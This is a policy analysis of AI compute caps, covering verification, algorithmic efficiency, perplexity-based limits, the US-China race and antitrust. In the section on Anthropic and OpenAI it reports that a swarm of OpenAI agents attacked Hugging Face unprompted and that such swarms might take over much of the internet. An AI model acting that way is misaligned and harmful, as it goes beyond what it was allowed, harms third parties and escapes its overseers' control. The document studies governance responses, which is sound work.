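*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would let governments stop training above a set amount of compute. The proposal combines controls in the chips with a worldwide chip registry, identity checks on cloud customers, export controls and production quotas. Three of these controls happen to suit the three units that could be capped: a training run, a facility and a whole organisation.

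A FLOP cap on a training run has to count operations across many chips, because one H100 would need about 80 years to perform 10^24 FLOP. A secure processor beside each chip could stop it at a separate limit, but that would not cap the run's total. To track the total, the processor would count the chip's operations and attach a digital receipt to each intermediate result, recording the compute used to produce it. The next chip would add its own receipt, and together the receipts would show the total compute behind the finished model. A developer might still divide a large run into smaller tasks, so someone would have to link the records from different places.

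Fixed sets would limit how many chips in a facility can work together, as Aguirre's approved connections would, but regulators could begin with slower cables or physical separation. Al Ramiah and colleagues think a first version could be ready in less than a year, though they admit that distributed training makes it less useful.

**Offline licences for entities.** Offline licences would meter each chip's operations, as Aguirre also proposes, even without an internet connection. The company's chips each perform about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days, so a regulator could halve the company's total by licensing half that amount per chip. Intel already sells processors with features that customers can activate later by buying a licence. Manufacturers could add basic compute licences to existing chips through software within about a year, but a skilled owner might tamper with the software or forge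 a licence.

The secure processors that the FLOP caps rely on need several more years of research. Ansari found no working prototype of on-chip metering for this purpose. H100s already count their operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them. He cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have the new hardware. If manufacturers started now, enough chips would have it between 2032 and 2034. Ansari concludes that the tools a treaty needs most are the least mature, and that the chip industry may become less concentrated before they are ready.

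### Inspectors inside companies

Governments could start sooner if they relied on human inspectors. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's AI companies. They could enter offices and data centres, question staff, and read internal messages, code and records of what the chips were doing. They would also compare chip makers' sales records with the computing power that companies declared. If the records showed that a company had bought 50,000 chips but it could account for only 45,000, the inspectors would know to look for the other 5,000.

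Inspection suits a per-entity cap best, because the inspectors follow the whole company. They could also enforce a per-run cap by reading each model's history, which a power meter can't reveal. Both governments would have to expose their companies' trade secrets. AI Frontiers argues that spies can already steal most of these secrets. That argument may persuade a government more easily than the company that owns the secrets.

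Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more cautious about relying on people alone. They describe six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. Whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence need little preparation, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Security features in chips, devices that intercept network traffic, and sensors such as power meters could be more reliable, though Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get round them until research has made substantial progress. The six methods are meant for work that uses thousands of chips for months, so they suit limits on a company of this size much better than they suit MIRI's limit of 16 chips.

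### The three units compared

The table uses the company with 50,000 H100-equivalents.

| | Per-run cap | Per-facility cap | Per-entity cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example limit | 10^24 FLOP | 5,000 H100-equivalents | 25,000 H100-equivalents |
| Effect on the company | Keeps all its chips and can do about 155 runs in 90 days | Keeps all its chips but needs ten sites | Loses half its chips but can do one run of 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
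| What it restrains | The size of one model | The number of chips in one place | The total compute of one owner or user |
| What inspectors need to see | Each model's history and what the chips are doing | Buildings, power use and connections | Sales, ownership and rental records |
| How a developer might avoid it | Training in stages, or leaving runs undeclared | Training across several sites | Using affiliates, undeclared rentals or another company's data |
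| Lawful activity it catches | Large models that turn out to be harmless | Any large data centre, whatever its work | Customer services and cloud computing |
| Most mature checks | Inspectors reading company records | Satellite images and visits to large sites | Chip sales records and cloud billing |

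## How the number is chosen and how long it holds

Any cap needs a number, and the published proposals differ widely. Miotti and MIRI would cap training at 10^24 FLOP, and Aguirre at 10^27. Scher and colleagues at MIRI say that many of the figures in their proposed treaty are guesses that need further study. They still favour a numerical cap because countries can argue for years about what a general promise means. They cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, as a precedent.

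### Where the numbers come from

MIRI's training ceiling is based on existing models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI lets anyone download, took about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling a little lower, at a level they expect to be safe with the methods of mid-2025. They preferred to err on the low side because too high a ceiling could be disastrous. The main strength of this approach is that it relies on experience with real models. But that experience doesn't show how far above 4 × 10^24 FLOP the danger begins, and it becomes less relevant as methods improve.

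One could instead estimate directly how much compute makes a model dangerous, but developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. Aguirre once estimated that AI that surpasses people would take 10^25 FLOP, but that doesn't explain why he set his ceiling at 10^27. Governments never justified their reporting thresholds either, as Hooker complained.

MIRI also considered what inspectors can find when choosing its limit on unregistered clusters. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 100,000 H100s are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They chose a limit of 16 H100s partly because a lower one would be even harder to enforce, though they say it might have to fall to eight. Basing the limit on what inspectors can find works only if the largest cluster someone could hide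 is too weak to train a dangerous model.

The AI Diffusion Rule set its caps to keep approved companies about a year behind the largest clusters that US officials forecast, without judging how much computing power would be dangerous. A cap set this way rises as the largest clusters grow, no matter how dangerous the most advanced AI becomes.

Supporters of pacing can start from the delay they want and work backwards to a cap. To stretch six months of critical research over two and a half years, for example, governments would need to slow it fivefold. In the simulations behind the estimates for a 15% cap, a tenfold cut in research compute slowed progress about sixfold. If that relationship holds, a company using 66% of its compute for capabilities work would have to cut that share to about 8%, or to between 3% and 11% using the simulations' 80% range. This method at least makes the cap's purpose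 explicit, so critics can dispute the goal and the model separately.

The Diffusion Rule's quotas come closest to being calculated from stated assumptions, since anyone who accepts the forecast and the one-year lag will arrive at the same numbers. MIRI's cluster limit follows partly from its training limits, which rest on judgement. Larsen and Dean estimate the delay a 15% cap would cause, so a reader can check the cap against a goal. Lifland and colleagues suggest shares of 70% and 25% only as examples.

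### How better methods erode a cap

Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor r each year. After t years, a training run at the cap can do what used to take

equivalent compute = cap × r^t

For a cap of 10^24 FLOP, this gives:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 |
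| 6 times | 6 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| 16 times | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^27 |

DeepSeek-R1 took four times as much compute as MIRI's ceiling allows. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer obeying the ceiling could match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months. If they become sixteen times as efficient each year, the developer could match it after six months, and after two and a half years could train a model that would now take more compute than Aguirre's ceiling allows.

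Erosion also matters for a joint project. If companies had to stop at 10^24 FLOP and the project at 10^25, companies could match the project's original models after about two years at the threefold rate, or ten months at the sixteenfold one. If the project had paused at 10^25 because its researchers saw something alarming, companies could soon reach the same point with less supervision.

### How fast methods are improving

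The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They studied only the pre-training of models from 2012 to 2023, as MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) explains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year, citing a 2024 study, so the sixfold row in the table is the top of that range.

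Measuring progress over many years is difficult because tests go out of date. Once most models answer nearly everything correctly, a test can't show which is better. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. They assume that

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α measures how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that converts the result into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Many models took overlapping sets of tests, so the 1,324 scores can be used to compare even models that never took the same test.

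With this scale, Ho and colleagues get a rate of efficiency improvement that is higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them. They concede that a single number can't fully describe a model. For instance, some Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that involved images.

MIRI published a much higher estimate the same month. Its author picked out models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached a given level of capability with less training compute than any model before them, then used the slope of a line through them to measure how quickly the compute needed for that level fell. The median slope was a sixteenfold drop a year, and a weighted average was about sixtyfold. After considering other studies, the author expected about a twentyfold drop over the next year, with an 80% interval from two to 200. If the rate stayed in that interval for three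 years, a model trained at a cap of 10^24 FLOP could by then be as capable as one that would have needed anywhere from 8 × 10^24 to 8 × 10^30 FLOP at the start.

This estimate measures catch-up, or how little compute a later developer needs to match what someone else has already done. That is close to what a cap's designers need to know, and it includes gains from post-training. A commenter on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thinks the estimate is too high, because developers increasingly tune models to the tests and test questions leak into training data. Newer models also do more reasoning before they answer, which can replace training compute with compute used when the model runs. The author replied that learning to reason is a better method, as the transformer was, but accepted that this shift in compute might make some comparisons unfair.

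Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates a gain of about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from two to 50, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Developers often don't disclose their training compute, so researchers fit trend lines to data from a handful of models, and one such line implied a gain of 30,000 times a year. More elaborate statistical methods also have problems. The newsletter's author once assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, and a critic showed that this might have made the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

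Gains may also not continue at these rates once a cap stopped models from growing, because some improvements help large models more than small ones. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, a transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older LSTM design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an analysis that accounts for a 6,930-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Improvements that depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, which leaves a factor of about 2.6, or roughly 9% a year, for all the others. If a cap held training at 10^24 FLOP and only those other improvements continued, a training run at the cap three years later would be equivalent to one of 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP at the start.

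This is encouraging for supporters of fixed caps, but they should not rely on it. The transformer experiment used models trained with at most 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of MIRI's ceiling, and did not test improvements in data or post-training. Training a model to learn from another model can save much compute at any scale. DistilBERT, a small language model from before the current boom, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. A cap would not prevent this as long as large older models were still available as teachers.

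### Lowering the cap or slowing the research

A treaty could lower its cap on a timetable to offset improvements in methods. If methods improved threefold a year, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to 3.7 × 10^22 after three years. If they actually improved sixteenfold a year, a developer within that lower cap could still do what took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. A timetable designed for the sixteenfold rate would cut the cap to 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP over the same three years, an amount a single H100 can perform in about three days.

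Even the slower timetable would undermine MIRI's limit on unregistered clusters, because sixteen H100s could perform 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP in 27 days. Governments would have to detect much smaller clusters, which Scher and colleagues expect to be the hardest to find.

MIRI therefore proposes restricting research as well. If the restrictions reduced the yearly gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, the cap would be equivalent to 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP after three years instead of 2.7 × 10^25. Steady improvement would at least give inspectors warning. Scher and colleagues worry more about sudden inventions, and about AI approaches unlike today's that might need far less compute.

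The treaty's technical body would also test models trained in the monitored band between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. If these models improved from one year to the next without using more compute, the body would know that methods or data had got better and could lower the limits. But developers in that band may use only approved techniques, so the body would learn little from their models about what a secret laboratory had discovered.

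### Who may change the number

Either the United States or China can veto raising or lowering MIRI's limits. The veto favours whichever country wants looser limits, because while methods improve, an unchanged limit permits more capable models every year. Even an emergency cut lapses after thirty days unless both countries agree to keep it.

A treaty could instead make the cap fall each year unless members agreed to hold it steady. A country that wanted to keep the old number would then have to persuade the others. However, some cuts would be unnecessary in years when methods improved slowly.

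Most of the pressure so far has been to raise the number, as with the French and German objections to the EU's reporting threshold and the increase in Aguirre's own limits. Companies know what they would lose from a cut, while its supporters have to argue from a disaster that has not happened. A serious accident could change that, but the dangerous model would already exist by then.

### Pachocki's limits on perplexity

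In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limiting what training achieves rather than how much compute it uses. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he asks developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would promise not to cross a limit until they reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Reuters reported that Sam Altman backed the idea.

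Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. The model reads the text one token at a time and gives a probability to each token that might come next. If p_1 is the probability it gave to the token that did come first, p_2 to the one that came second, and so on for N tokens, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p_1 + ln p_2 + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity. A log-perplexity of 0 would mean the model predicted every token with certainty. GPT-3.5 scores about 0.99, which corresponds to a perplexity of 2.7, so on average it is as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. GPT-4 scores about 0.91. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. These scores were measured on OpenAI's own code, the text it relies on most to track its progress.

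Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be. That range corresponds to a perplexity of about two, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. He extrapolated the range from recent progress and does not propose it as the limit. According to do Rosario's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (2026), he set neither a first limit nor a starting date. His example of a milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026) notes that he does not specify who would check whether developers had reached it.

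Pachocki wants limits soon because he thinks AI could produce a burst of improvements in pre-training as early as 2027. Such a burst would quickly make a compute cap outdated. A perplexity limit would last longer, because if it were set at 0.7, a developer who reached that score with a tenth of the usual compute would still have to stop. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* prefers perplexity to compute alone for this reason. Developers can also measure perplexity during training and stop before they reach the limit. But inspectors would need access to the model itself, since they can't learn its perplexity from satellite images or chip sales.

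### What a perplexity limit would miss

Perplexity does not reflect what developers do after pre-training. Pachocki concedes that reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores. A limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's score might therefore have permitted most of what OpenAI achieved in those years. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he acknowledges that OpenAI had little unseen text to test on.

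Companies are also hard to compare because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well overall, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250. If the first scores 1.0 per token, where lower is better, the second scores 0.8 and appears much more advanced. The forum user Davidmanheim (2026) complained in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple limit would bind Anthropic sooner. OpenAI employees replied that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference was easy. Davidmanheim answered that a company acting in good faith shouldn't leave its competitors to explain why a rule is unfair.

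Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, suggested dividing by the text's length in bytes instead of its number of tokens. Companies would still need a shared set of test documents. Microsoft could report a directly comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model because it uses OpenAI's tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test set. That set would be a poor choice for an industry limit, since a model might predict OpenAI's code badly just because its developer writes code differently.

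A company might also cheat by making its score worse. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks a developer could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities the developer cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that it would be trivial to sabotage the score deliberately on a known set of documents, but thinks most other measures would be easier to game. Secret test documents would help if inspectors could prevent leaks and replace the documents regularly.

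A perplexity score can mislead even when it is reported honestly. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a warning from Google DeepMind researchers that low perplexity does not prove accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) finds that the less accurate of two models can have the better, lower score. For example, on a series of questions with two possible answers, a model that always gives the right answer a probability of 60% is always correct and has a log-perplexity of 0.51. Another model gives the right answer a probability of 99% on four questions out of five and 30% on the fifth. It is wrong a fifth of the time, but its log-perplexity is only 0.25 because it is so confident when it is right.

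Later limits would also be hard to space. Some text is unpredictable, so no model can reach zero, and Pachocki doesn't know how low a score is possible. He expects smaller drops in perplexity to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach that minimum. If developers agreed to lower the limit by 0.05 at a time, each step might allow a bigger jump in capability than the one before.

Like Lifland, Stein-Perlman objects to limits on training runs because unused methods would pile up while companies waited, and China might steal them. He would rather cap the compute used for AI research or delay the use of new models.

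Perplexity might be more useful for revising a compute cap than for replacing one. Each year, a treaty's technical body could have a model of a fixed size trained with the best known methods and measure its perplexity on secret documents. If perplexity fell from one year to the next, the body would have a reason to lower the cap, and governments would not have to agree beforehand on what level was dangerous. The body would need other tests to detect gains from post-training.

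## Capping alone or together: unilateral and reciprocal adoption

A company or country that adopts a cap first risks falling behind rivals that don't. Rodriguez (2026) describes this problem among companies in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. Every week that one company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers. Even if they all agree that a slowdown would make AI safer, none wants to slow down first.

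### Why both rivals keep racing

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to cap their AI development or race. Each rival that races creates danger that lowers both scores by 3 points. If only one races, it also gains 4 points for pulling ahead, and the other loses 4. These numbers are invented. A's score comes first in each cell.

| | B caps | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A caps** | 0, 0 | −7, +1 |
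| **A races** | +1, −7 | −6, −6 |

If B caps, A scores 1 by racing and 0 by capping. If B races, A scores −6 by racing and −7 by capping. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and score −6, although both would have scored 0 by capping. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The dilemma exists only because each rival values the ground it could gain by racing (4) more than it fears the danger it would create (3). Someone who believes, like Yudkowsky, that superintelligence would kill its owner too would rate the danger far above 4, so capping would be the better choice even if the rival races. A government that mainly fears domination by its rival would still see a dilemma.

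The table also changes if one rival depends on the other. Suppose A is ahead and B gets half its progress by following A's work. If A caps and B races, B has less to follow and moves half as fast, so it gains only 2 points of ground and creates 1.5 points of danger. The top right cell becomes −3.5 for A and +0.5 for B, and the other cells stay the same.

If B races, A now prefers capping (−3.5) to racing (−6). More generally, if the follower slows by half, the leader does better by capping alone as long as the ground at stake is worth less than three times the danger that one racer creates. B still prefers to race, but only by half a point, so a modest reward or penalty could persuade it to cap.

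### How much of its lead the United States would lose

Scher and colleagues expected a Chinese company to catch up about six months after an American halt. That is roughly the present gap, which implies that Chinese companies would keep their current speed until they caught up. In December 2026, ChinaTalk doubted that they could keep up that speed, estimating that China was six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work.

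ChinaTalk calls the way Chinese companies follow American ones "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader. Chinese companies train on the answers of American models (distillation), and by waiting a few months they can buy the same training data and practice tasks for much less money. They can also read about or steal methods that American researchers have already shown to work.

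The estimate starts with two figures from other researchers. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, counting from public release. The policy group IFP puts the leading American companies' computing power at about 16 times that of the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage alone should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. Based partly on DeepSeek's published distillation experiments, IFP estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months.

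The two methods agree well, though neither is precise. Epoch AI's figure leaves out the time that Anthropic and OpenAI use their best models internally before releasing them. ChinaTalk would add two months to the lead for this, making the present gap about nine months instead of six or seven. ChinaTalk also calls the evidence on distillation scarce, and other estimates of distillation's effect vary a good deal.

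These figures suggest that Scher and colleagues are right about when China would catch up after a complete halt, but that its progress would then slow. Chinese companies could match the existing American models after six or seven months by continuing to study them. To go further, they would have to rely on their own work, and their own compute alone would have brought them to that level only about 13 months after the halt. They might pass it sooner, because what they had learned from American models would still help them.

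A cap that slows American companies would shrink their lead less than one that stops them. If a sixteenfold advantage in compute is worth 13 months, and each step in capability takes a fixed multiple of compute, then every halving of the advantage shortens the lead by a little over three months. The 15% cap that Larsen and Dean propose would cut their imaginary company's capabilities work by a factor of 4.4. Applied to all American companies and no Chinese ones, it would reduce the compute-based lead from 13 months to about six. If drafting still halved that lead, the United States would be about three months ahead. ChinaTalk also concludes that limits of this kind would give up a sizable part of the lead but probably not all of it, and argues that this strengthens the case for American regulation without waiting for an agreement with China.

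ChinaTalk also considers a different policy, in which American companies keep developing models but wait longer to release them. If they waited an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from each new model, and the gap might not shrink at all. However, this would not slow the development of dangerous models inside the American companies.

Lifland and colleagues also argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones, because the Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse American methods to steal. They recommend starting with domestic rules and extending them internationally as early as possible.

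The more China depends on American work, the more an American cap slows it down, but American companies are trying to end that dependence. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. If the safeguards hold, China will fall further behind, but a later American cap will slow it less. They may not hold, since Anthropic itself expects attackers to find ways around them, and a grey market in China resells access to Claude. Companies also find it hard to hide what a model does when it writes software on a customer's machine, and software skills are what an AI system most needs to help build its successor.

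The case against capping alone depends partly on why a lead in AI matters. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with President Trump, who wrote in September that "whoever wins AI wins". If that is true, a three-month lead is much worse than a seven-month one, because it leaves little room for mistakes. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, is open to pacing but thinks a full pause would be a blunder if the United States had to resume from a worse position.

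The American advantage may also shrink for other reasons. The Brussels Times reports that China is adding electricity capacity much faster than the United States, where local opposition blocked or delayed about 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If the American lead is shrinking, a cap that shortens it by three or four months might eliminate it.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what it would lose. He argues that nobody has explained how a small advantage in AI models turns into military domination, or why models should matter so much more than factories, energy and alliances. If AI does become powerful enough to outweigh them, he sees no reason to assume that the United States will still control it.

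### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the improvement of AI so that safety work can keep up. His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being told to. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

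His plan has three steps, which can overlap. Each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which puts it at much less of a competitive disadvantage than a cap would.

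Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, goes further by proposing a law that would require risk assessments, tests and embedded evaluators, and limit both AI's self-improvement and the overall pace of development. He still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely.

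A law could cap the compute that companies use to improve capabilities. Amodei would rather let an agency block any model that passes a capability threshold but lacks corresponding safety measures, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He gives no values for the thresholds. He also wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help develop the next one. Lifland and colleagues suggest a similar rule with a period of nine months.

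At the same time, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed the start of its next model's pre-training by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Smaller research projects are continuing and will make up for part of the lost time. Anthropic will also keep each new frontier model out of research on more capable ones for 14 days after training it.

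Anthropic has postponed one training run without limiting its size, and it can still use its chips for other work in the meantime, so its compute is not capped. Still, Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He puts their lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months in most cases, so six weeks is roughly an eighth to a quarter of that lead. At least one competitor, Google, was not waiting and released four models between mid-October and 18 November.

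Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can confirm when training starts. Anthropic had already told prospective shareholders in October that it had delayed a new base model by more than a month. The post treats this as evidence that the delay is real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But a rival deciding whether to slow down in return needs better evidence, and needs it during the delay.

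Sam Altman and Greg Brockman responded within hours in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to keep building AI but limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", raising the limits as safety methods improve. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system, so the limits are meant to apply to everyone, including careful developers. They would use perplexity and other tests to decide when a developer has reached a threshold and must show that it has adequate safeguards.

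Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. OpenAI will therefore publish its own perplexity scores. The scores give other companies something to match, but Altman and Brockman don't explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the limits.

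Rodriguez notes that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This protects OpenAI's competitive position, but if every company had such a rule, the least cautious one would set the standard for the rest.

### How China has reacted

China's Foreign Ministry dismissed Amodei's September essay as fearmongering, according to The Brussels Times, and the state-run newspaper Global Times called it a Cold War playbook. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the newspaper's charge that the proposal would preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" and exclude China from AI governance. Amodei's essay gives some grounds for this charge, since it combines pacing with tighter chip export controls and action against distillation so that democracies' lead stays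 "as large as possible".

From China's point of view, a mutual slowdown on those terms would freeze it in second place just as its advantage in electricity began to matter. President Xi told his American hosts in September that AI should remain under human control, but he did not agree to slow it down, and Trump was no keener to do so. The two governments instead set up a line for reporting AI incidents.

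In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci accepts that Amodei may be right about the threat but thinks he should stress it less. Falcucci would base an agreement on what both countries stand to lose. That approach suits a cap meant to limit dangers that exist whichever country is ahead, because either country could accept it without conceding that the other deserves to lead.

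It is not entirely clear whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined, and Mowshowitz asks him to say so in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If he would, his objection to a pause is about relative power, and a reciprocal agreement could address it. If he would not, his real reasons are the benefits of AI and his confidence that companies can build it safely.

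### Making one cap depend on another

A reciprocal cap binds one party only while its rivals accept and keep an equivalent one. In the table, if A promises to cap only as long as B does, B can no longer race alone. B gets 0 if both cap and −6 if both race, so it caps.

This works only if B believes the promise. When a follower that depends on the leader races, the leader scores −3.5 by keeping its cap and −6 by going back to racing, so B might guess that A would keep its cap anyway. A government could make the threat more believable by writing the lapse into law, for example by having the cap expire after a year unless officials certify that the rival has adopted one too. But if the rival refused, the government would then have to let its cap lapse even if capping alone was still safer.

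A cap can also start at once and lapse later, or start only when everyone has agreed. Anthropic's first slowdown pledge, as Tech Trenches describes it, applied only if every rival did the same, so a single company could keep it from taking effect. A cap that starts at once gives the others some evidence of good faith, and the date it lapses gives them a deadline. *Coordinated Pausing* considers a narrower trigger, in which developers could all pause if one of them discovered a model with sufficiently dangerous capabilities. They would have no obligations until then.

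Rivals can limit their risk by cutting compute in small stages. Suppose the United States and China each reduced their compute for capabilities work by 10% every three months and verified each other's cut before making the next. By IFP's figures, a country that secretly skipped one cut would gain about two weeks on the other. But halving the compute would take seven cuts, or nearly two years, which may be too slow if AI could automate its own development in 2027.

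Countries that start from very different positions will disagree about what counts as equivalent national quotas. The following example uses imaginary totals with IFP's ratio of 16 to 1 and ignores drafting.

| Rule | US chips | Chinese chips | US lead from compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 1,600,000 | 100,000 | 13 months |
| Both cut by half | 800,000 | 50,000 | 13 months |
| Quotas of 4 to 1 | 400,000 | 100,000 | 6.5 months |
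| Equal quotas | 100,000 | 100,000 | None |

Equal cuts preserve the American lead, which is what the Global Times accuses Amodei of wanting. Equal quotas would make the United States give up 15 of every 16 chips while China gave up none. Negotiators could compromise on a ratio in between and let it narrow over several years if both sides complied. Equal ceilings on each training run are easier to agree on because neither country has to give up chips, but they do little to change the countries' relative power.

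An agreement on a reciprocal cap also has to specify how a joint project counts. If the United States and its allies ran a project exempt from the cap, China could reasonably treat it as an American breach and let its own cap lapse. If the United States and China both belonged to the project and had the same access to its results, its work would not give either country a reason to leave the agreement.

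In the version of the table with a dependent follower, any penalty worth more than half a point would persuade B to cap. MAGIC and MIRI's treaty would both penalize countries that stay out by refusing them chips. Amodei would keep export controls and restrict China's access to foreign data centres while seeking coordination with it. Mowshowitz supports three bills on chips and chip security for this purpose.

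These measures slow China, so they reduce the disadvantage of capping alone. However, they give China little reason to join a cap unless joining would end them, and each chip that the United States then allowed China to buy would reduce the lead that Amodei wants to protect. American negotiators would have to decide whether to use the controls to win an agreement or as a substitute for one.

### Why companies can't simply agree among themselves

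American companies could in principle adopt a reciprocal cap without waiting for their government or for China, but antitrust law is an obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, according to the US law firm Holland & Knight. Courts treat an agreement between competitors to restrict output as one of the clearest examples of such a restraint.

Whether an agreement is legal depends largely on which of two tests a court applies. If the agreement's only purpose is to restrict production, it is illegal whatever its effects, and the firm thinks even a compelling safety argument is unlikely to change that. If the restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, the court weighs its benefits to competition against its harms. Companies would therefore take much less legal risk by funding safety research together while each set its own pace than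 by agreeing to slow down together, even if the motive were the same.

A shared limit on training compute would be among the legally riskier agreements, because competitors would be agreeing to use less of something their product requires. An allocation cap is harder to classify. Companies that moved compute from research to customers would sell more of their current services. But they would also be agreeing to improve those services more slowly, and Holland & Knight warns that a court could object to that too.

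Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. That is probably right for steps a company takes alone, such as accepting evaluators or publishing its standards. It is less clearly right for one company's promise to stop at a certain size if another does. Such a promise would best solve the companies' incentive problem, but it is also the most likely to look like an illegal agreement.

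Existing law offers only partial protection from antitrust liability. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act covers some joint research, but Holland & Knight doubts that it goes far enough and recommends involving the government. Amodei suggests government mediation or a waiver of antitrust restrictions. Congress could exempt agreements on specified safety limits, perhaps requiring an agency to approve each one so that companies could not use it to fix prices or divide up customers.

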